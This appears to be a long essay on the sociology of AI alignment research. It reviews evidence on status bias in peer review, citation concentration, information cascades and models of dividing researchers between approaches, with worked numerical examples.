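Prominent alignment researchers have changed their minds or their jobs, and this can affect a field quite differently from a death. If Varga announces that working on deception detection was a mistake, he keeps his reputation and may take his group and his followers with him to the next topic. Collaborators would leave the old topic, as they do after a death, but outsiders would have less reason to enter it because its best-known expert has just called it unpromising. His presence might also deter outsiders from entering whatever topic he takes up next.

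If a leading alignment researcher moves to an AI company and continues the same work, he may have a larger team and better models, which could make him more intimidating to rivals. But if the company stops him from publishing, outsiders might be the only people publishing on the topic.

These events are also less useful as evidence than deaths, because research results can prompt them. Nanda's team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority because its tests had gone badly. If other people then left the topic too, they could have been reacting to the tests, the announcement or both.

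Alignment has also had too few such changes to average out the differences between them. With 452 deaths, the confidence interval for the rise in non-collaborators' papers ran from about 2.5% to 15%. All else being equal, a study of ten departures would have a margin of error almost seven times as wide and couldn't reliably distinguish a 40% rise from chance.

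## Whether attention follows reputation, and what concentration does to a field

Newcomers usually start by reading researchers whose names they recognise. This is a good rule if people become well known through good work. But the sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that fame also leads to more fame, because well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for work of the same quality. He called this the *Matthew effect*, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about more being given to those who already have. If the effect is strong, Ruth can't infer much about the quality of Varga's papers from how widely they are read.

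### One manuscript, three versions

Famous researchers may write better papers, which makes the Matthew effect hard to measure. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using a single paper. Vernon Smith, the 2002 Nobel laureate in economics, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. The editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name.

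The cleanest comparison covers 313 reviewers whose invitations did not name an author. They could learn the name only from the manuscript, after agreeing to review it.

| Name on the manuscript | Advised rejection | Advised acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |

If a journal used two of these reviewers and accepted the paper only when neither advised rejection, the paper would pass review about 60% of the time under Smith's name, 27% with no name and 12% under Inoua's.

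Smith's name also made people more willing to review the paper. When the invitation named him, 38.5% of those who replied agreed to review it, compared with 30.7% when it named no one. When it named Inoua, 28.5% agreed, but the difference from 30.7% could be due to chance. Reviewers who knew Inoua's name when they agreed judged the paper less harshly than those who learned it later, which offset part of the penalty for his name.

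Trusting a name can be reasonable when a reviewer can't check something, such as how carefully the authors cleaned their data. But reviewers who saw Smith's name also agreed more strongly that the data supported the conclusions, even though all the reviewers saw the same data and conclusions. Huber and colleagues think reviewers who knew Smith's earlier work automatically assumed this paper was good too.

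Their experiment used one paper, one journal and two names about as far apart in status as possible, and the reviewers knew that their reports would be part of a study. Weaker signs of status seem to matter much less. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, varied the author's country and university, and found only weak evidence that either made a difference. Both results could be right, since a Nobel prize is better evidence of a researcher's ability than a post at a good university, which also has many mediocre researchers.

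*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* provides evidence from real decisions at 71 leading computer science conferences, some of which hide authors' names from reviewers. It reports that people new to a conference had a smaller share of its papers where reviewers could see the names. Conferences choose their own rules, so other differences between them might explain the gap. In any case, hiding names would only partly protect newcomers to alignment, because many researchers post papers online before review and forum posts carry their authors' names.

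### When the names disappeared

Merton told a story about a manuscript by the physicist Lord Rayleigh that was missing his name. A committee rejected it as the work of a crank, but found merit in it after learning who had written it.

Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, studied a similar accident on a larger scale. Anyone can send a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, and its staff announce each one by email. Between 2000 and 2003, staff who were short of time often typed "et al." in the announcement instead of listing every author. Readers could still find the missing names by opening the proposal.

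Simcoe and Waguespack treated authors as eminent if they had ever chaired one of the organisation's working groups, a job rather like editing a journal. Proposals from busy periods might do badly for other reasons, such as sloppy last-minute writing. The economists therefore compared how much eminent and ordinary authors lost when their names went missing. Their simplest model implies these publication rates for proposals that people sent in on their own initiative:

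| Announcement | No chair among the authors | Chair among the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Names shown | 5.5% | 15.5% |
| Names missing | 0.5% | 3.9% |

Having a chair among the authors gave an advantage of ten percentage points when names were shown, but only 3.4 when the chair's name was missing. About two-thirds of the advantage therefore came from readers seeing the name in an email. The version published in 2011, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, puts the share at up to three-quarters.

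Only 127 proposals had a chair whose name was missing, so the estimate is fairly fragile. When Simcoe and Waguespack added each proposal author's past publications to the model, hiding a chair's name no longer made a difference, while hiding the names of people with many publications still did. Readers may have been responding to a record of good work more than to rank.

Names mattered mostly because they led people to read a proposal. The organisation received about 80 new or revised documents a week, averaging 23 pages each, and nobody could read them all. Proposals with a chair's name visible came up on more of its mailing lists, where authors could get comments and improve their drafts. But names made no difference to proposals that a working group had more or less commissioned, because people were going to read those anyway. Nearly half of the commissioned proposals were published.

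Simcoe and Waguespack also asked whether readers were being unfair. If readers were lenient with eminent authors, some weak proposals by chairs should have been published, and the chairs' published proposals should have been cited less on average than other people's. Instead, the chairs' proposals were cited more often in other standards documents and about as often in patents. The results for citations in academic journals were unclear. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively conclude that the names were a useful guide to quality.

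On this evidence, Ruth is reasonable to read familiar names first when she has 80 documents and one afternoon. But even if reputation is a good guide on average, relying on it will make her miss good proposals by unknown people, who will then get fewer comments and have less chance to improve. After a few years their work may really be worse than the famous authors' work, partly because few people read their early proposals.

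### What a prize adds

The French Academy has 40 seats. Merton pointed out that someone who just misses the last seat may be as good as the person who gets it. Economists can compare people like these to estimate the effect of the honour itself.

Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, studied appointments to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives selected American biologists large research budgets and considerable prestige. The money might improve a scientist's later papers, so they looked at papers published before the appointment, whose contents couldn't change. They matched 3,636 of these papers with papers by scientists who had won early-career prizes but not the appointment. The two papers in each pair had appeared in the same journal and year, and had gathered citations at almost the same rate until one of the scientists was appointed.

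Citations to the winners' papers then rose slightly and briefly. Papers two or more years old showed no visible gain. Papers from the year just before the appointment gained 24 extra citations over the next ten years, compared with a baseline of 68 for a typical matched paper. That gain would move a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. MIT News' *How the Matthew effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity* gives the overall rise in the published version as 12%. The 2012 version also had a 12% figure, but it came from a looser comparison of papers written after the appointment, some of which may have been better because of the money.

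The gain was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals. It was also larger for papers on new subjects and for younger or less-cited scientists. So people relied on the honour most when they had little other evidence of a paper's quality. These conditions are common in alignment, where the subject is new, much of the writing appears outside journals, and nobody can easily check whether a research programme will work.

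This small effect is consistent with the large one in the peer review experiment. The Howard Hughes scientists were already distinguished, and most of their readers probably knew of them, whereas Inoua was almost unknown and Smith was a laureate.

*On the causal effect of fame on citations* (2024) found a larger effect on citations in economics and finance. Papers in these subjects usually list authors alphabetically, so a famous author's position depends on surname, whatever the quality of the paper. The study estimates that a paper by the most prolific author in economics and two research assistants would rank 30 percentile points higher, on average, with the famous name first than with it second or third. The effect was strongest for papers with three authors, where "et al." would hide the famous name if it wasn't first.

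### Popularity without names

Famous researchers' work is usually popular too, so a reader who picks it may be responding to the author's name or to the work's popularity. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (Chupilkin, 2026) separated the two by using AI agents as readers and leaving out the authors' names. Each agent, a fresh session of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, received the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025 and chose which to read in full.

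Chupilkin set up ten communities of 100 agents, who chose papers one after another. In five communities, each agent could see how many earlier agents had picked each paper. In the other five, agents could not see these counts.

| Average per community | Choices hidden | Choices visible |
|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen by each agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Papers that at least one agent chose | 74.8 | 53.4 |
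| Gini coefficient | 0.753 | 0.844 |

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally people, or in this case papers, share something. To calculate it here, take every pair of papers, find the difference in how often agents chose them, and add up the differences:

$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |c_i-c_j|}{2PC}$$

In this formula $c_i$ is the number of agents who chose paper $i$, $P$ is the number of papers and $C$ is the total number of choices. The double sum counts each pair twice. If four papers share ten choices as 4, 3, 2 and 1, the coefficient is 0.25, and if they share them as 7, 3, 0 and 0, it is 0.6. The coefficient is 0 when all papers are chosen equally often, and approaches 1 when one paper out of many gets every choice.

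An agent could choose each paper only once, so the coefficient had a lower ceiling in this experiment. If all the agents in a community with visible choices had picked the same 14 papers, the coefficient would have been about 0.88. It was actually 0.844, so the agents in these communities agreed on most of their choices, with a tail of papers that few of them picked. Where choices were hidden, the ceiling was about 0.85 because agents chose more papers. The shorter lists in the communities with visible choices therefore explain a little of the difference in inequality.

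The communities mostly had the same favourites whether or not their agents could see earlier choices. Visible choices mainly drew readers away from the less popular papers. Early luck also mattered. When a paper was ten percentage points more popular than expected among the first ten agents, it stayed about three points ahead among the next 90 if choices were visible, and hardly ahead if they were hidden.

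Chupilkin then created the luck deliberately. He took 20 papers of middling popularity and, in each of 20 new communities, made a random half of them look as if they had already been chosen five times. Agents chose a paper 60% of the time with this head start and about 14% of the time without it. The same papers appeared in both groups, so their quality can't explain the difference.

The experiment shows that readers with no careers, grants or mentors to worry about can still crowd onto the same papers, and that a visible count can be enough to cause this even when nobody knows who wrote what. But it can't show how strongly people would react to the count. All 1,000 agents in the first experiment came from one model and had much the same tastes, whereas human readers differ in training and interests. The agents also never had to spend a day on a paper they had picked, so they couldn't learn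 to ignore the count, as a person might after wasting several days on popular but useless papers.

Chupilkin adapted his design from an earlier experiment in which people chose music, and he cites several studies in which false signs of popularity changed what people chose. So the direction of the effect probably isn't specific to AI, though its size may be. The results apply more directly to researchers who let AI agents choose their reading. If Ruth's agent ranks alignment posts by their votes, she may follow the crowd without seeing the vote counts.

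### Do large fields get stuck?

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that large fields are harmed when attention concentrates on a few papers. They analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In subjects that published more papers each year, the most-cited papers tended to stay the same. New papers had difficulty getting noticed unless they cited work that was already famous, and important new papers couldn't gain attention gradually.

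On their account, people with too much to read fall back on the papers everyone knows. A researcher who sees ten new papers a month can read each one and decide what it adds, but one who sees a thousand may sort them by which famous paper they resemble and overlook an idea that resembles none of them.

A field also ages as it grows and might settle on its best papers simply with time, so Chu and Evans included the calendar year in an analysis in their supplementary information. Publishing ten times as many papers was still associated with a more stable list of the 50 most-cited papers, and the difference was about as large as for 15 more years of age. They also followed individual authors in electrical engineering, the largest subject. When the field was ten times larger, the same author was about two percentage points more likely to cite a paper from the most-cited 0.1% and about two points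 less likely to cite one from the bottom half.

Part of the stability could arise because chance affects rankings less when citation counts are larger. If one paper can expect 12 citations a year and another 10, chance alone will put the second ahead in about three years out of ten. If the field grows tenfold and they can expect 120 and 100, the second will come out ahead in only about one year in twelve. The list of leading papers would then change less even if researchers were just as open to new ideas. This wouldn't explain why the same authors cite famous papers more as their field grows, so their behaviour probably changes too, though two percentage points is not a large change.

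Good work should also attract a large share of the citations. If one paper introduces a method that works and 40 others introduce methods that don't, a healthy field will cite the first paper far more often and stop using the other methods. A stable list of most-cited papers may therefore mean that researchers have found the right foundations. Chu and Evans accept that their analysis can't directly rule this out. They doubt that any early set of papers could guide a whole field for decades, which is reasonable, but they haven't shown it.

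They show that citations are more concentrated in larger fields, and they have some evidence that size contributes to this. They don't show that concentration slows discovery, because they measured citations and had no separate measure of each field's discoveries. They also had no natural experiment, like the deaths of star scientists, that concentrated citations in one field but not in an otherwise similar one.

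A better test would be how researchers respond to strong contrary evidence. A famous paper's earlier popularity did little harm if researchers quickly stop relying on its main result once it fails, but something is wrong with the field if they keep citing it for ten years as though the result still held, however good the paper once looked.

Alignment is tiny compared with electrical engineering, and researchers in some parts of it may still be able to read most of what matters. In the analysis, though, growth from 300 papers a year to 3,000 counts the same as growth from 30,000 to 300,000, and alignment is growing quickly enough that it could move a long way along that scale within a few years. It is uncertain whether the pattern holds for such small fields, but a newcomer in 2030 may depend more on a short list of famous papers than one who joined in 2016 did.

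### Crowding where the data are

Researchers' tools can also lead them to work on the same topics. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), later accepted by *Nature*, studied 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. It used a language model to identify about 311,000 papers that used AI methods, from older statistical techniques to today's language models.

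The study represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. It then measured how widely the points spread in random batches of papers. Batches of papers that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller range of subjects than batches that didn't. The range was smaller in all six sciences and in more than 70% of about 200 smaller fields. Scientists who built on AI-based work also engaged with one another 22% less.

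Scientists who used AI nevertheless published about three times as many papers a year as other scientists and received nearly five times as many citations. A biologist would therefore have good personal reasons to do what others are doing, even if biology as a whole would learn more from her doing something unusual.

Hao and colleagues found that a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding had almost nothing to do with where AI methods spread. The availability of data mattered much more. A scientist who wants to use machine learning needs thousands of training examples, so she picks a protein or a star survey that comes with them.

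The study compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't, so it can't establish that AI caused the narrowing. Scientists may use AI mainly on problems that were already crowded, and those problems might have stayed as crowded without it. Covering 4.63% less ground may not be harmful if the missing topics were unpromising. The study also leaves out computer science, and therefore most alignment research.

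Still, it is a useful warning against blaming every crowded topic on deference. Interpretability researchers have often studied the same few models because anyone can download them and run existing software on them. Ruth could choose one of Varga's models for that reason even if she had no opinion of Varga. A funder who wanted more variety might achieve more by paying someone to release a new dataset or a well-documented model than by telling newcomers to think for themselves.

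### A map of who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured a different kind of concentration, in co-authorship. They counted alignment, deceptive models and extinction risk as AI safety, and fairness, accountability and present-day social harms as AI ethics. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 45% were purely about safety, 46% purely about ethics, and the rest mixed the two.

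They then built a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, linking coauthors. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. If the same people had chosen partners without regard to field, the share would have been about half.

However, about half of the authors had a mixed record. The percentages for safety, ethics and the whole network are consistent with one another if the calculation counts only collaborations between people who are clearly on one side. If so, it excludes many people who work in both fields, and the 83.1% figure may overstate how separate the two communities are.

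Roytburg and Miller also say in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between safety and ethics, but their detailed results are about authors. They found the shortest chain of co-authors connecting each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, and 88.1% of these chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors.

Most of this concentration has nothing to do with the divide between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors, the figure was still 86.4%. In most networks, a few people know a great many others. The shuffled result is what one would expect if the best-connected authors linked any two groups of researchers, however the groups were drawn.

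The study has stronger evidence of a divide in how many people could reach each other at all. Of pairs with one person from each side, 16.9% were connected within five steps, against 21.5% when the labels were random. The best-connected authors seem to reduce the divide. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 people with the most connections, the share of collaborations that stayed on one side rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. This is at least a case where prominent people bring groups together, though having many co-authors isn't the same as being a leader whom others follow.

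None of these figures measures deference, because co-authors may disagree about almost everything, and hundreds of newcomers may adopt Christiano's views without ever working with him. The conference data also leave out preprints, company reports and forum posts, where much of the argument about alignment takes place. Benson-Tilsen's essays on Yudkowsky would not appear on this map, and neither would most of Yudkowsky's own writing.

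Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations partly because citations are hard to interpret. A researcher might cite Olah because she has built on his work, because she expects reviewers to look for his name, or because she thinks he is wrong. Citation counts would show how much attention leading alignment papers get, but someone would have to read the citing papers to see whether the researchers had checked anything. A student could start with the car circuit, collecting every paper and post between 2020 and 2026 that relied on it and counting how many gave evidence for it beyond the original example.

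## When following others pays: models of herding and divided effort

Even a full count of who checked the car circuit wouldn't show whether the field would have done better with fewer followers. Economists and philosophers have studied that question with mathematical models, in which they set the right answer and calculate how often a group finds it. The models leave out almost everything about real research, but they show which assumptions produce crowding and when crowding is harmful.

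### How two choices can end learning

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently showed how sensible people can make the same mistake by copying each other. Banerjee suggests that academics choosing "hot" topics may be one example. The model by Bikhchandani and colleagues is easier to follow with numbers.

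Suppose newcomers to alignment choose one after another between two research programmes, A and B. At the start, each programme is equally likely to be the better one. Every newcomer privately forms an opinion that is right two times in three. She can see what earlier newcomers chose, but not what they thought. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she flips a coin.

Mei chooses first and has only her own opinion to go on, so when she picks A, everyone knows she favours A. Omar chooses next. If he also favours A, he picks it. If he favours B, his opinion and Mei's cancel out, so he flips a coin.

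Say Omar picks A too. Ruth, who is third, can work out how much the two choices tell her. If A is the better programme, the chance that Mei and Omar both pick it is

$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac59$$

The second term covers the case where Omar favours B but the coin sends him to A. If B is better, the chance that both pick A is

$$\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac29$$

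Their choices therefore favour A by odds of 5 to 2. If Ruth's own opinion favours B, it does so by only 2 to 1, which leaves the odds at 5 to 4 for A, so she picks A whatever her own opinion is.

Tomas, who is fourth, knows that Ruth would have picked A in any case, so he learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same odds she did, so he also picks A, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade. Even when two hundred people have joined programme A, the only evidence behind it is what Mei and Omar revealed.

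The cascade can easily be wrong. Mei and Omar both pick the better programme with probability 5/9 and both pick the worse one with probability 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they choose differently, which shows that they held opposite opinions, so Ruth and Tomas start afresh as if they were Mei and Omar. If $w$ is the chance that the newcomers eventually settle on the worse programme, then

$$w=\tfrac29+\tfrac29w,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\tfrac27\approx 29\%$$

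A newcomer who ignored everybody else would be wrong 33% of the time, so copying helps her only a little. If 25 newcomers wrote down their opinions before seeing anyone's choice and then voted, the majority would be wrong only about 4% of the time.

In a later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculated that people in this model always get less than half the improvement they would get from pooling what they know. They gain least when their individual judgments are poor. If each newcomer is right 55% of the time, the crowd is right about 57% of the time. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, researchers did about as well as chance at predicting which ideas would work. If newcomers judge whole programmes no better than that, they will learn almost nothing from each other's choices.

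Banerjee gives a more extreme example, in which 100 people choose between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Common knowledge favours A by 51 to 49, but 99 of the 100 have private information favouring B. If the one person whose information favours A chooses first, the next person's information cancels hers, so the next person relies on common knowledge and also chooses A. The same reasoning applies to everyone after them, and all 100 eat at A.

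### A leader who knows slightly more

Now suppose that Varga chooses first, and everyone knows that he is right 70% of the time. If Omar disagrees, his opinion no longer cancels the first choice, because the odds that Varga is right are 7 to 3 and the odds that Omar is right are only 2 to 1. Omar therefore follows Varga, and so does everyone else. The crowd is now wrong 30% of the time, slightly more often than without an expert.

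Bikhchandani and colleagues prove a general version of this. If everyone after the first person is equally well informed, people from the third onwards do better when the first is slightly less accurate than the others, rather than slightly more. In the example, Varga has to be right more than 71% of the time for later newcomers to gain from having him go first. To be as accurate as the vote of 25 ordinary newcomers, he would have to be right about 96% of the time.

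If Mei chooses before Varga, both their choices reveal what they think, and the chance of ending up on the worse programme falls from 30% to about 22%. According to the 2021 survey, the Talmud describes a high court whose judges voted from most junior to most senior, and some courts, including those of the US Navy, still do something similar. A research group could do the same with little effort by having its junior members write down their views before the senior ones speak.

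Stubborn people can also help the group. If Omar always follows his own opinion instead of flipping a coin, the chance of a wrong cascade falls from 29% to 24%. His own chance of being right doesn't change, because he was undecided anyway. But if Ruth disagrees with the two people before her and picks B regardless, her chance of being right falls from 56% to 44%. Everyone after her would learn something from her choice, but only she would be worse off. Followers harm others by hiding what they know, which Banerjee calls a "herd externality". He shows that a group might want to stop its first few members from seeing each other's choices.

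A group can escape a wrong cascade even if few of its members follow their own information. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) finds that wrong cascades eventually break if the person in position $t$ follows her own information with probability $c/t$, where $c$ is a constant. If $c$ were 5, for example, the hundredth person would do so 5% of the time and the thousandth 0.5% of the time. Only about 31 of the first thousand people would follow their own information, most of them early on.

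### What breaks a cascade

Cascades in the model are fragile, however many people have joined. Suppose a published test of programmes A and B favours B and is as reliable as one newcomer's opinion. The public odds in favour of A drop from 5:2 to 5:4. The next newcomer who favours B will then choose B, and people start learning from each other again.

A few such results make a large difference. When each person's opinion is right 75% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate an 81% chance that the thousandth person is in a correct cascade. With an average of ten public results per thousand people, the chance rises to 98%.

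They also describe a farming village in New Mexico where a new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old kind. Adoption rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later because the villagers decided the hybrid tasted worse. If this was a cascade, it broke because anyone could taste the corn. Alignment researchers have no equally simple way to test whether a method will work on much more capable systems.

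Real crowds may also be harder to break than the model's. Ruth knows exactly how little two hundred followers prove, but a real newcomer may count them as two hundred independent opinions. And when people conform because they would lose their jobs otherwise, or because everyone needs compatible tools, each new follower makes the crowd more stable. A field that ignored several good tests would therefore look more like one where people conform because of salaries or shared tools than like a pure information cascade. Interpretability researchers did respond to DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders, but those tests were much stronger evidence than one person's opinion, so the response doesn't show which kind of crowd they were.

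Publishing reasons solves more of the problem. If Mei and Omar had explained what they thought and why, Ruth could have added her own opinion to theirs, and so could everyone after her. As the opinions accumulated, the group would almost certainly find the better programme. Even publishing a probability would help. When Omar only announces that he chose A, nobody can tell whether he was sure or flipped a coin, but if he said "I put A at 50%", anyone who knew what Mei chose could work out his own opinion.

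Voting and sharing reasons both work best if people make their mistakes independently. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, argue that scientists lose this independence as they work more closely together. Scientists who share data, methods and collaborators understand and trust each other's results more, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the results are correct. For example, a researcher who repeats a colleague's experiment with the same software may just repeat the colleague's mistake.

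### Ten researchers and two approaches

Too many researchers can choose the same approach even when they are all right that it is the better one. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists in 1787 who give the phlogiston theory of burning a 51% chance of being true and Lavoisier's chemistry 49%. An experiment then reverses the numbers. If every chemist works on the likelier theory, they all switch. Each choice is defensible, but someone assigning the work would have kept some chemists on each theory.

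Suppose ten alignment researchers can work on approach A or approach B. With $n$ people, A works with probability $0.6n/(n+2)$ and B with probability $0.4n/(n+2)$, so each extra person helps less than the one before. The two outcomes are independent. One success is enough, and the chance of at least one is 1 minus the chance that both fail. With six people on A and four on B, for example, it is $1-(1-0.45)(1-0.267)$, or about 0.60.

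| On A | On B | A works | B works | At least one works | At least one works, if an approach needs eight people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 49% | 13% | 56% | 49% |
| 8 | 2 | 48% | 20% | 58% | 48% |
| 7 | 3 | 47% | 24% | 59% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 45% | 27% | 60% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 43% | 29% | 59% | 0% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few people who leave A. The tenth person on A adds less than one percentage point to A's chances, but would add 13 points to B's. The exact split matters much less, since anything from five to eight people on A does nearly as well as six.

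The last column differs only in assuming that an approach has no chance of success with fewer than eight people, perhaps because it needs a large shared system. In that case, all ten researchers should work on A. With twenty researchers, it is again better to divide them, since twelve on A and eight on B have a 67% chance of at least one success, compared with 55% if all twenty work on A. So even if a small field is right to concentrate on one approach, it may need to divide its effort once it has doubled in size.

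Kitcher gives a more general rule for the case in which each extra researcher helps less than the last. He assumes that at most one approach can succeed, and that with $n$ people approach $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i(1-e^{-kn})$. Here $p_i$ is its chance with unlimited staff, and $k$ measures how quickly it responds to extra people. With $N$ researchers in all, the best number on approach 1, the more promising one, is

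$$n=\frac{kN+\ln p_1-\ln p_2}{2k}$$

If $p_1$ is 0.6, $p_2$ is 0.4, $k$ is 0.3 and there are ten researchers, the formula gives 5.7, so about six should again take the better approach. If $k$ is only 0.03, the formula gives more than ten, so all ten should. Dividing a field therefore makes sense when it has many people, when the approaches respond quickly to extra people, or when their prospects are similar.

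It also matters whether the approaches fail together. If they can never both succeed, the six–four split has a 72% chance of success. But if B can work only when A does too, the four people on B add nothing, and the chance falls to 45%, which is worse than putting everyone on A. For instance, two alignment methods that both depend on models writing out their reasoning honestly would spread the risk poorly.

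### Can ambition divide the work?

If each of the ten researchers asks Varga which approach is more promising, he will truthfully answer A ten times, and all ten will work on A. The harm comes from the question they ask. If they asked where one more person would be most useful, and he kept track of where the others were working, he would send four of them to B, so deference could produce the best split.

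Kitcher thinks that selfish researchers might divide themselves well between approaches without a leader. Suppose each approach that works earns a prize, and everyone working on that approach is equally likely to win it. If all ten researchers work on A, each has a 5% chance of a prize, while someone who moves to B alone has a 13% chance. Researchers keep leaving A until six or seven remain, when nobody gains by moving. In this example, researchers who want the prize end up at or very near the best split, while those who simply choose the approach more likely to work all stay on A.

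Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applies similar reasoning to the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argues that this custom distributes scientists efficiently across projects when a second success would add little value, as when two teams find the structure of the same molecule.

*Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens 2013) examined several ways this could go wrong and leave a programme with far too many people. It could also go wrong in the worked example. Suppose a respected leader dismisses B, and everyone comes to believe that even unlimited staff would give it only a 10% chance instead of 40%. Someone thinking of moving to B alone now expects a 3% chance of a prize, less than the 5% she has on A, so nobody moves. Prizes can't correct a shared mistake about an approach's prospects, and deference can lead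 a whole field to make the same mistake.

Early successes can cause the same mistake. Duede and Evans point out that people naturally use a new method first on the problems that suit it best. Symbolic AI, for example, did well at chess and theorem proving but later struggled with less orderly problems, so researchers who judged its prospects by its early record would have been too optimistic.

Minimum team sizes are another obstacle. If all twenty people work on A, and B needs at least eight, one person who moves to B alone gives up a 2.7% chance of a prize for no chance. If eight move together, each has a 4% chance. Kitcher therefore thinks that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can make a community more flexible, because a laboratory director who changes direction takes a whole group along. Nanda's team at DeepMind changed direction in much this way. If everyone in a field insisted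 on thinking independently, approaches that need many people might be harder to start.

Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. Alignment researchers often can't, so their rewards are papers, citations and jobs, which depend on what reviewers and employers already value. If most reviewers work on A, a researcher may expect more credit for a minor improvement to A than for a promising start on B, and ambition would then draw more researchers to A.

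Strevens notes that grant agencies can pay people to enter neglected areas, but that even the US National Science Foundation has very little power over who works on what compared with an imaginary planner in full control. A large philanthropic funder in a field as small as alignment may come closer to that level of control.

### When sharing results ends a search too soon

In both kinds of model so far, the only harm a researcher could do without copying opinions or pursuing a prize would be to choose the approach more likely to succeed. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed that a group can abandon a better method even if its members share all their evidence and reason about it correctly. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), he simulated scientists who choose between an established method with a known success rate and a new one that might be slightly better or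 slightly worse. Each scientist uses whichever method she thinks is better, sees how often it works, and tells the result to the colleagues she is in touch with. They all update their beliefs and choose again.

Suppose the established method works 50% of the time and the new one 55%. A scientist who tries the new method on ten cases has about a 10% chance of seeing three successes or fewer. If she tells everyone, they may all conclude that the new method is worse and go back to the old one. Nobody will then produce the results that could change their minds. If each scientist talks only to two neighbours, some won't hear about her results for a while and will keep testing the new method. Their better results can eventually persuade the others to return to it.

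In the simulations in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2010), groups with few connections settled on the better method more often, while well-connected groups decided faster. Zollman compared this with research on stomach ulcers, where most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers after a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in the stomach. The idea revived only in the 1980s. In the simulations, a well-connected group could also do well if its members started with strong opinions that took a lot of evidence to change. But stubborn scientists who also rarely talked to each other did badly, because they stayed divided for too long.

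*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) objects that having fewer connections helps only in a narrow range of cases. It varies the settings of Zollman's model and finds that the benefit matters mainly when learning is hard, with few scientists, small experiments and methods that differ only slightly. In easier conditions, well-connected groups are about as reliable and still faster. The example shows why. If the new method worked 80% of the time, the chance of three or fewer successes in ten cases would be below one in a thousand. If it worked 55% of the time but the scientist tried it on 100 cases, she would almost never see a success rate as low as 30%.

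Their objection is a good reason not to tell scientists in general to talk less, but its implications for alignment are less clear. Small groups with small, noisy experiments are closer to Zollman's original settings than a large medical trial is. But in the model, anyone who tries a method gets an unbiased, though noisy, measure of how well it works, whereas alignment researchers usually measure a substitute for that. More such results could make a well-connected group and a poorly connected one equally confident in the wrong method. A poorly connected group also learns more slowly, which is a serious disadvantage if powerful AI will arrive within a few years.

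The scientists in Zollman's model defer to nobody's opinion, yet they still drop a good method together. So alignment researchers who abandoned an approach at the same time were not necessarily copying a leader.

### Other ways to keep alternatives alive

A field can preserve a variety of research without restricting communication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* describes a 1996 model in which scientists who dislike risk each divide their time among several lines of research. In alignment, this would suit a researcher with two small projects that run on a laptop better than one whose employer gives her computing power for a single project.

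In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) simulated scientists searching a landscape in which height represents the importance of what they find. Followers look at what others have done, while mavericks avoid ground that others have covered. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks spur followers to do more, so a mixture of the two is ideal in many fields. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) found errors behind this conclusion and argued that seeking novelty is not necessarily the best strategy, so the simulation is weak support for recruiting mavericks.

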